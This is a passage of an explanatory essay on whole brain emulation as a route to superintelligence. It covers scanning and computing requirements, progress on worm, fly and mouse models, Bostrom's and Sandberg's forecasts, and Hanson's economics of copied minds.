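# Whole brain emulation as a path to superintelligence: feasibility and risk

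## What it takes to emulate a brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to run a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into a software model of the brain's working parts, and run the model on powerful enough hardware. If the model were faithful enough, the resulting software mind (the "emulation") would remember, decide and behave much as the scanned person would have. No one has yet achieved this for any animal.

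Brain emulation comes up in discussions of advanced AI because people can copy software and speed it up by buying faster hardware, which they can't do with a brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore counted emulation among the possible routes to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, but he did not expect emulation to get there first. Most technical discussion still starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. The roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom called a first draft, sets out what the technology would require. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ground seventeen years later, with much better data on what microscopes and computers can do.

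### Emulation and simulation

Computer scientists use "emulation" for software that reproduces the inner workings of another machine, as when a laptop runs an old console game by mimicking the console's processor and memory. A simulation can be looser. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve that word for a model with only some of the original's relevant properties, and their formal definition turns on what happens inside. Let a system have a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let it produce outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. To emulate the first, it must also follow the same internal rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. (Bostrom's book muddies this a little by using "simulation" for the last step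 of the process as well, the running of the finished model.)

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

An emulation cannot be expected to match the original brain exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs from almost the same starting point drift apart. Living brains, however, keep working despite noise. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

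### One brain, three steps

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres and contains some 86 billion neurons. These cells collect electrical signals along branching fibres and, when enough signals arrive together, send a brief pulse (a "spike") down a longer fibre, the axon. An axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the spike releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. The connections keep changing because brains learn and remember by strengthening, weakening, growing and pruning synapses, a process called plasticity.

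The first step is scanning, which at this level of detail destroys the brain and so begins after death. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image every section with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are 50 nanometres across or less. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a scan would need a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, where 50 is the depth. Current estimates are similar, often assuming cubes 10 nanometres on a side, which have about the same volume.

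Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each with 91 beams and running day and night at 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain they list is one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the whole. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years, compared with 80 for the mouse. Their own estimate for a human brain is higher, at 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. The microscopes' real output varies between 100 and 200 million voxels a second, which is large enough a range to account for the difference.

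Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging its structures until a light microscope can resolve them. In the best demonstration so far for tracing every neuron in a sample, a method called LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours on a standard instrument. At that pace a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, already collects voxels about 56 times faster, and if it could do so at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to roughly 16,000 microscope-years. Such microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying enough to finish in one year would cost $3 or $4 billion. But nobody has combined that speed with that resolution, and ExA-SPIM's published resolution is more than ten times too coarse, so the 16,000 figure is best read as an engineering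 target.

The next step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software aligns the sections and traces each neuron from one to the next. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people have to find and repair these mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed from a patient with epilepsy, reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each neuron and had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells when the data came out. At that rate, a whole brain would take some 300 billion hours. A newer AI system, PATHFINDER, made proofreading 84 times faster in tests on high-quality images, but that would still leave more than three billion hours, so translation has to become almost fully automatic. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that many experts expect this soon, and they are probably right, given how quickly AI has improved at comparable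 tasks.

Tracing the wiring is only part of translation, and probably the easier part. The model must also specify how strong each synapse is, how readily each cell fires, and how quickly it recovers. Some of these values can be inferred from shape, since in one region of mouse cortex the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But electron microscope images show outlines and almost no chemistry. Expansion microscopy reveals more of the chemistry because technicians can stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, about twenty in current protocols. In small animals, researchers can also record the living neurons first and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. They cannot do that for a whole human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure alone as an unsolved problem.

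The last step is running the model, which Bostrom calls simulation. The simplest widely used scheme represents each neuron by a single number, its voltage, which rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time, and resets after a spike. More realistic models divide the neuron into compartments whose voltages influence one another, and track the currents through several types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles cross the cell's membrane. A computer updates these values about every tenth of a millisecond. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings to sense and act on, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that even a convincing virtual world would take only a tiny fraction of the computing required to simulate the brain.

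### Parts and local rules

The central claim of the 2008 roadmap, on which the feasibility of emulation depends, is that modellers can emulate a brain without first understanding how it produces thought. They need a database of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and the behaviour of the whole should then follow. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how any of the games work. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if rhythmic activity across the brain turns out to matter for combining sensations into concepts, a model with correct neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone knew that it mattered. They concede that researchers need some grasp of function to decide which data to collect and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

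Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that a brain can be emulated rests on several assumptions. A computer must be able to calculate whatever brain activity affects behaviour. Scientists must understand the brain's lowest-level components well enough to model them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the model. Modelling the brain and a few other parts of the body must be enough. The claim does not require a theory of consciousness if the goal is only to reproduce behaviour.

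Whole brain emulation depends most on one further assumption, scale separation, which holds that above some level of detail, the brain's behaviour does not depend on anything finer. One can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following individual atoms, because the scales of the atomic events and the large-scale pattern are so far apart. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, and small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two plausible places for a gap in the brain. One is the synapse, where a simple description of its effect on signals might replace its detailed chemistry. The other lies between single molecules and their concentrations. They also accept that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Experiments have shown that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes sometimes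 have large effects. But every serious proposal already includes each neuron, so the open question is whether an emulation also needs finer detail.

### How much detail, and how much computing

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible models into eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be needed. Two participants hoped a coarser model would be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include detail down to the arrangement of proteins in the cell.

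| Level | What the model tracks | Computing (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Year $1 million buys the computing, commodity trend | Same, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Neurons, connections, firing, changing state of synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages, state of chemical modulation | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
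| 6. Metabolites | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2087 | 2044 |

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the usual measure of computing speed. For level 5, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into 10^15 compartments, allow 10^3 operations to update each one, and assume 10^4 updates a second, which multiplies out to 10^22 FLOP/s. Each factor is a round guess, and they call the figures debatable.

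The dates depend on how fast computing gets cheaper. For a $1 billion project, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract about 11 years from the supercomputer dates, which puts level 5 in 2022 on their optimistic projection. Nothing close to the required 10^22 FLOP/s existed then. El Capitan, the 2025 report's benchmark machine, reaches about 1.7×10^18, and supercomputers typically cost some $600 million. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) owned by the AI company xAI, could in theory exceed 10^20, but only at the low precision that AI work tolerates. The optimistic projection was wrong, but the slower one, which puts level 5 at about 2049 for the same budget, could still be right.

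More recent estimates are lower. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 10^19 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that even a version with five compartments per neuron would need only a cluster on the scale of Colossus. This second estimate is about a thousand times lower than the level 5 figure, but it is for a coarser model. Five compartments in each of 86 billion neurons make about 4×10^11 compartments, over two thousand times fewer than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. The newer estimates are also rough. For a mouse brain with the same memory, the 2025 report gives about 0.1×10^15 FLOP/s in one place, while Schons's essay gives 5 to 10×10^15.

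A group at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. It used a simple model that gives each neuron a single voltage. The group guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. We can therefore learn a good deal about computers from the simulation, but very little about any particular brain.

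*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) treated fitting a brain into memory as fairly easy and raw speed as the harder requirement. The Fudan run also exposed the opposite problem, with processors spending much of their time waiting for signals from one another. From the leading supercomputers of 2004 to El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,000-fold but memory only 540-fold. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives, instead of at every time step, could cut computation by a few orders of magnitude, but all the synapses would still have to be stored in memory.

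### Why a scan does not show how a brain learns

A connectome records the brain at one instant. Researchers can estimate a synapse's strength at the moment of death from its size, but not how it would have changed after another hour of use. Many synapses are known to grow stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed, but simple versions of this rule fail when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts. Lasting changes also take hours or days and involve chains of molecular events that are hard to monitor in living tissue.

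To measure a rule for how activity changes a synapse, an experimenter wants to see the synapse before and after a known period of activity. Imaging a whole brain at synaptic resolution kills the brain, so it can show the synapse before or after that activity, but not both.

Both reference models in the 2025 report leave out long-term plasticity. According to the report, an emulation built this way could not form new memories, so it might answer a question and later have no trace of the conversation. This falls short of the roadmap's standard for a successful emulation, which includes the full human capacity to learn. Such an emulation would also be a poor route to superintelligence, since research is mostly learning.

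One reason for hope is that the rules by which synapses change may be largely the same in everyone. People's brains seem to differ mostly in their wiring and the strengths of their synapses, while the way synapses change may depend more on the type of cell. If so, researchers could work out the rules once, in small animals and in human neurons grown in a dish, and apply them to any scan detailed enough to identify the cell types. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend roughly this strategy for inferring how neurons function from their structure. It is unknown whether rules found in a dish would hold for a human brain over months of ordinary life, and small errors in how a mind learns could add up over that time.

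### Objections about the level of detail

According to the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones holds that an emulation would have to work at the level of molecules, and that this makes the project infeasible. If the premise is right, the conclusion largely follows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, which $1 million would not buy until 2111 even on the trend that has already proved too fast. Today's molecular simulations cover a few microseconds at best, while the events that matter in a neuron often take milliseconds or longer. There is some reason to share Jones's worry, since nobody designed the brain to keep its levels separate, the way engineers design a computer chip so that its logic does not depend on the exact behaviour of its electrons.

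Molecules matter, but a model probably doesn't have to follow each one. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed this for the spike in 1952, with equations that reproduce its shape and timing from the average behaviour of ion channels in the membrane. Brains also function despite constant molecular noise, so an error smaller than the noise should do no harm. I am less confident about plasticity, which depends much more on molecular machinery and for which no one has equations of comparable quality. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building models of the same small system at several resolutions to see at what point extra detail stops making a difference.

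The philosopher Mandelbaum points out in *Everything and More* (2022) that a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other substances that change how neurons behave. Some of them can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. This seems to be a decisive argument against copying only the connectome, but the 2008 roadmap never proposed that. Its level 5 includes the state of chemical modulation, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters.

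Mandelbaum anticipates the reply that emulation could model the brain in finer detail, and argues that this would remove emulation's appeal, which was that nobody had to understand the whole brain, because finer models require more knowledge. This argument conflates data about the brain's parts with a theory of how those parts together produce a mind. A finer model needs far more data and more computing, but it does not need a better theory. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that, if anything, coarse models need theory most, because a modeller has to know what a whole brain region computes.

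According to what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory of consciousness, only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences, so an emulation would have none. This matters for superintelligence only if a mind without feelings would also lack the motivation to do anything, which Mandelbaum thinks is a real possibility. But an emulation, by definition, reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, including whatever gets a person to work on a problem. If it sat idle when the original would have worked, it would have failed as an emulation because it behaved differently.

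The practical side of Mandelbaum's objection is harder to answer. Chemists have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them the kind neurons use as signals, but current expansion microscopy can stain for about twenty proteins in one piece of tissue. Schons concedes that hundreds of distinct molecular labels might be needed. Each extra round of staining and imaging would add to a scan that would already take 16,000 microscope-years on the most favourable assumptions.

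## Why Bostrom expected AI to come first, and the record since

Bostrom argued in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* that whole brain emulation would probably work eventually, but that some other form of AI would probably reach superintelligence first. Neuroscientists have since built working models of parts of small nervous systems, while AI companies have progressed much faster without emulating brains.

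### Feasible, but not soon

Emulation does not depend on a theory of thought, so most of the remaining work is engineering, and engineers can improve microscopes, tracing software, cell models and computers a little at a time. In a 2014 essay for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies, "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". For this reason, he was fairly confident that it would eventually succeed.

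Early success with emulation was also easy to rule out, because anyone could list the machines and methods that did not exist yet. Bostrom wrote that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, or before roughly 2029. Following the 2008 roadmap, he thought the prerequisites might exist around mid-century, though he was very uncertain. He could not rule out early AI because nobody knew how many ideas were missing, and someone might have the right idea the next year.

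Bostrom distinguished three grades of success. A high-fidelity emulation would keep the knowledge, skills and values of the person scanned. A distorted emulation would do most of the same intellectual work but have some inhuman dispositions. A generic emulation would be more like an infant, without the adult's memories or skills but able to learn most of what people can learn. He expected imperfect emulations to come first, and in the essay he predicted "a distorted human-ish mind" before a faithful copy.

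He also expected some warning before the first human emulation. Researchers would start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and work up through larger animals to humans, so the public would see emulated animals well before an emulated person. The warning could be short if neuron modelling were the last technology to mature. Scanners and computers would by then be able to handle a human brain, so a modelling method that worked on a small animal might work on people soon afterwards.

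Bostrom thought "neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations" would probably arrive before a complete emulation did. Neuromorphic AI, as he used the term, borrows computing principles from brains without copying any one brain. A laboratory halfway to an emulation would have learned a good deal about how brain circuits compute. Programmers could then combine the useful principles with ordinary software and ignore the rest of the biology.

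### From one emulation to superintelligence

An exact copy of a person would be no smarter than that person, but it could run faster. Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do whatever a human mind can, but orders of magnitude faster, and his simplest example was an emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, since five hours would give it nearly six years of uninterrupted thought. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it would gain most in work like mathematics and programming, and much less where it had to wait for experiments.

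Copying would add to this, because a second copy of an emulated expert would need only more hardware, whereas training a second human expert takes decades. A thousand copies, all starting with the same skills, could divide up a project. Researchers could also try small changes on one copy and keep whatever helped.

None of this would happen automatically when the first emulation ran. Even the crude Fudan simulation would have to run about a million times faster to reach 10,000 times human speed. How quickly an emulation became superintelligent would therefore depend on how much spare computing power was available when it arrived.

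### Two forecasts from the time

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put dates on all this by running 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one, his program drew at random:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred near level 5 of the roadmap (ion channels and currents);
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for computer prices, which together with the budget fixes the year the hardware becomes affordable;
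- a start date for serious scanning work within the next 30 years, followed by a delay of about ten years, give or take ten, before scanning succeeds;
- a much more uncertain delay, with a spread of 30 years, before neuroscientists can turn scans into working models.

Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In the simulated futures where it arrived at all, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. In a fifth of all the simulated futures, computers never became good enough.

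Sandberg described the model as little more than his own guesses combined, and some of its results are more sensitive to the inputs than others. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved only to 2059. But the share of futures in which the hardware never arrived rose from 20% to 51%, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common final obstacle.

That second change matters for the warning Bostrom expected. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people will see emulated mice for years while human brains remain too expensive to emulate, and the first human emulation will use up its project's whole budget. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, and $1 million might immediately buy hundreds of human emulations or one very fast one. In a long tail of Sandberg's runs, it bought billions of emulations,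 though he was unsure how seriously to take those runs.

The other forecast came from a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the hundred most-cited AI researchers who were asked. The groups gave very similar answers about the other approaches. Neither group was neutral, since the conferences probably attracted people who already took emulation seriously, while the most-cited researchers had built their careers on other methods. Bostrom also reported a survey in which leading AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a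 50% chance by 2050, fourteen years before Sandberg's median for emulation.

### The worm

Critics of emulation often cite *C. elegans*. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which they had pieced together from several animals. It included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). Researchers now have about ten complete wiring diagrams from individual worms, but they still have not produced a working emulation.

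OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels and a simulated body that can crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals in this model ran from neurons to muscles but not from the body back to the neurons, and that the team had to borrow many ion-channel values from other species. The model does not follow chemical trails, seek out a preferred temperature or learn, as real worms do. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, linked sensing and movement in a feedback loop and reproduced a realistic zigzag crawl, along with some basic combining of sensory signals. It clearly improves on OpenWorm but still covers a small part of what worms do.

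The worm's wiring turned out to be a poor guide to its activity. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. Signals often took routes the wiring diagram would not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry much of this signalling.

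This probably doesn't undermine Bostrom's claim that emulation needs no theoretical breakthrough, but it makes the remaining work look harder. Researchers lack basic measurements. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and, Schons reports, less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings too fast for tracking software. Most of its neurons also use graded signals instead of spikes, so it is an odd first test for methods meant for brains like ours. Even so, work on the worm has shown that modellers can have the complete wiring of 300 cells and still be far from reproducing the animal.

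### The fly

Models of the fruit fly brain have given better results with far more neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 of the fly's neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple equation, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used software to predict which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

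Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that raises the fly's proboscis to feed. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. The model also identified the known neurons for grooming the antennae. It predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, contrary to an earlier suggestion, and experiments on living flies confirmed the prediction.

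Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because it includes a screen of 106 cell types for whether activating them makes a fly extend its proboscis, and most of them don't. The model was right about 101 of the 106, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. Without the screen, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a crude model. Its mistakes were informative because they involved neurons that inhibit others or release neuropeptides, and the model has no background activity for an inhibitory cell to suppress and leaves out neuropeptides. It also leaves out gap junctions and internal states such as hunger.

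*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires an emulation to have, at minimum, nearly all of the neurons, accurate wiring, activity on the timescale of spikes, and a diversity of cell types. The fly model does well on the first three but falls short on cell types, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this brain model to a virtual fly body. The simulated fly walked towards food, stopped to groom off virtual dust, and fed. Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the score of the 2024 model, which Shiu's group had tested without a body on the roles of neurons in feeding and grooming. It therefore does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like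 a real one.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical note published two days later, is much more careful. The engineers read out a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and set by hand how strongly each affected steering or speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual system was running, but the note calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affected behaviour. Plasticity and learning were largely missing, and Andregg accepted that the fly could not form long-term memories.

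Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington soon showed that the walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. Srinivas Turaga, who studies such models at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, suspects that a random network might have done as well. This is a strong objection to treating the walk as evidence of a copied fly, but it doesn't apply to the feeding result, because that result had already disappeared when the wiring was shuffled. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

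One of Eon's difficulties was that its map stopped at the neck. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published a map of a male fly's nervous system that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million connections and call the map the largest of any brain so far by number of neurons. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eye to the nerves that drive the legs.

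The map does not produce any behaviour by itself, though within days people online were showing "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these demonstrations worked. One was trained so heavily on a single song that it hardly used its visual input and could not play other songs. Others added a flexible learning system on top of the wiring, and that system accounted for most of the performance. Mineault concludes that getting from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

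### The mouse

Mouse brain modelling is at a much earlier stage. The Allen Institute in Seattle cites a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse's 70 million. Modellers of mouse cortex have had to infer much of the wiring from statistical rules because nobody has mapped enough of it. A model of one patch of cortex can reproduce patterns of neural activity, but it cannot control a whole mouse, so researchers have no whole-animal behaviour to compare with a real mouse's.

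The largest recordings cover about a million neurons at once, a little over 1% of a mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and, by 2033, to build what a complete wiring diagram would need. Proofreading a whole mouse brain the way the fly maps were proofread would not be feasible. At the labour per neuron spent on the male fly, it would take more than 18,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace.

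A larval zebrafish may be more useful in the near term. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of the combined data is now public. Modellers could use such data to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, which they will need to do for any brain too large to record in full.

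### Dates, costs and the competition

Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years for around $100 million, though the project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. If that emulation works, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten more years, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 more years. Sandberg's 2064 median falls within the delays Schons allows for.

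These are guesses by someone who wants the work funded, and they have no track record because nobody has finished even the first step. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. In Bostrom's terms, they would be closer to an infant than to a copied scientist. They would therefore have to learn, and current models mostly leave out learning.

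Synthetic AI, which developers design or train without copying a brain, has advanced much further than brain emulation. By late 2026 the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. No emulation of any animal can yet do everything the animal does. Bostrom's forecast that AI would come first looks very good.

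AI could bring emulation sooner. Schons is sceptical, because the work involves a long chain of steps with physical tissue, and chemistry limits the speed of many of them. That seems right for scanning but less so for translation, where AI has already made tracing neurons far cheaper. Even a large speed-up would be unlikely to make emulation arrive before superintelligent AI, because an AI that could bring human emulation forward by decades would have to be extraordinarily good at research and would probably be close to superintelligence already.

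Bostrom's argument that emulation would come with warning now looks weaker. Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a more basic limit than computing power, so neuron modelling may well be the last piece to arrive, which is the case Bostrom treated as an exception. Scanning would probably still reveal the project, since a government or company would find it hard to buy and run thousands of microscopes unnoticed.

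### The spillover that has not happened

Bostrom's stated reason, that progress on emulation would produce advanced AI, has had much less support than his conclusion. The leading AI systems are artificial neural networks trained mostly on text and other data. They did not grow out of partial emulations, and their designers did not take the architecture from a brain scan. They could be called neuromorphic in a loose sense, since early neural networks borrowed the idea of simple connected units from biology, and Bostrom's 2014 essay lists neural networks and reinforcement learning among the things already known about the brain. But that borrowing happened decades before anyone had a whole-brain model of a fly, so it gives his reason little support.

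So far, AI has helped brain emulation research more than that research has helped AI. Google's researchers use neural networks to trace neurons through microscope images, and the engineers behind Eon's simulated fly used machine learning to make its legs move.

This does not refute the spillover argument, which was about what would happen if emulation research got close to success, because the research never got that close. The stronger explanation for the outcome, which Bostrom also gave, is that emulation had to wait for many missing technologies and AI did not. A spillover could still occur, and some people are working towards one. Andregg lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one purpose of Eon's work, alongside uploading people.

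## Hanson's Age of Em: an economy of copied minds

If human emulations arrived before any other AI that could do most people's jobs, their first large effects would probably be economic, because an employer could copy a trained worker like a file. The economist Robin Hanson has worked through this scenario in unusual detail. He set out the core argument in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and expanded it in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, which he calls "ems".

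Hanson assumes that the technology exists and then applies standard economics, physics and social science to it. He assumes that emulations arrive before other human-level AI, that they are cheap to run and copy, and that they compete in lightly regulated markets. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, apart from a limited set of small changes he calls tweaks. This supports his assumption that emulations arrive first, because engineers who could design minds from scratch would not need to copy human ones.

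### Why wages fall

The essay derives its main result from the choices of one emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but not her job or possessions. She has no strong feelings about having a copy around, so she will probably agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages, so nobody has to give it money.

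Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their pay down, and the lawyer keeps agreeing to be copied until pay reaches her minimum. Most lawyers might refuse to be copied, but as long as a few agreed and could not conspire to keep wages high, pay would still fall to the lowest level that any of them accepted. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. The same would happen in other trades, since copies could train for any job that paid more than their minimum plus the cost of learning it.

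The lowest wage that workers would accept would then fall too. Lenders would prefer to back capable people who were willing to work for very little, because they would be the most likely to repay, and each copy would start with its original's values. After many rounds of copying, most workers would descend from the people with the lowest demands. The remaining lower limit on wages is the cost of staying in existence, which for an emulation is mainly hardware rent. If an hour of hardware, power and cooling costs c, someone can profit from another copy as long as the hourly wage w is above c, so copying continues until w is close to c. In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of c once 1,000 people had been scanned to compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks existed.

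Emulations on this pay need not go hungry or fall ill, since they could live in comfortable virtual worlds. Hanson also did not expect them to be as poor as possible, because competition would preserve any leisure that made them more productive. Wages would even make up a larger share of world income than they do now, because there would be so many more workers.

Given Hanson's assumptions, the argument is hard to fault. A law limiting copies would prevent the outcome it predicts, but every country would have to enforce the law, or the work would move to wherever copying was legal. Hanson thought this would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance.

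### Clans, spurs and speed

Employers who could hire any number of copies of the best person for a job would have little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original. The originals would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Members of a clan would trust one another more than family members do now, and would share finances and legal liability.

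Most jobs would be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that end, or retire, when the day is over. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who has one good night's sleep. The hospital saves the surgeon's state the next morning and starts every later shift from it, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learned would be lost.

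Hanson expects emulations to see ending a spur as choosing not to remember a day, though it looks a lot like killing someone. His model requires only that some capable people see it that way, whether or not they are right, since they would accept the work and the others would not.

Hanson assumes the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human. A fast worker would then cost no more per thought than a slow one. His typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed and could complete a century-long career in about five weeks, before its job had changed too much. Distance matters more at higher speeds. Light takes a twentieth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres, which feels like a twentieth of a second to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Beyond that distance, conversation would start to lag, so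 Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities.

### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. For the age of em, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month, based on two arguments.

Hanson estimates that factories and machine shops can already produce machines equal in quantity and value to their own equipment in one to three months. The economy doesn't grow that fast because the new machines need workers, who take about two decades to raise and train. Once factories could make emulated workers as quickly as they make machines, this limit would disappear. Hanson attributes little of the resulting growth to how fast emulations think.

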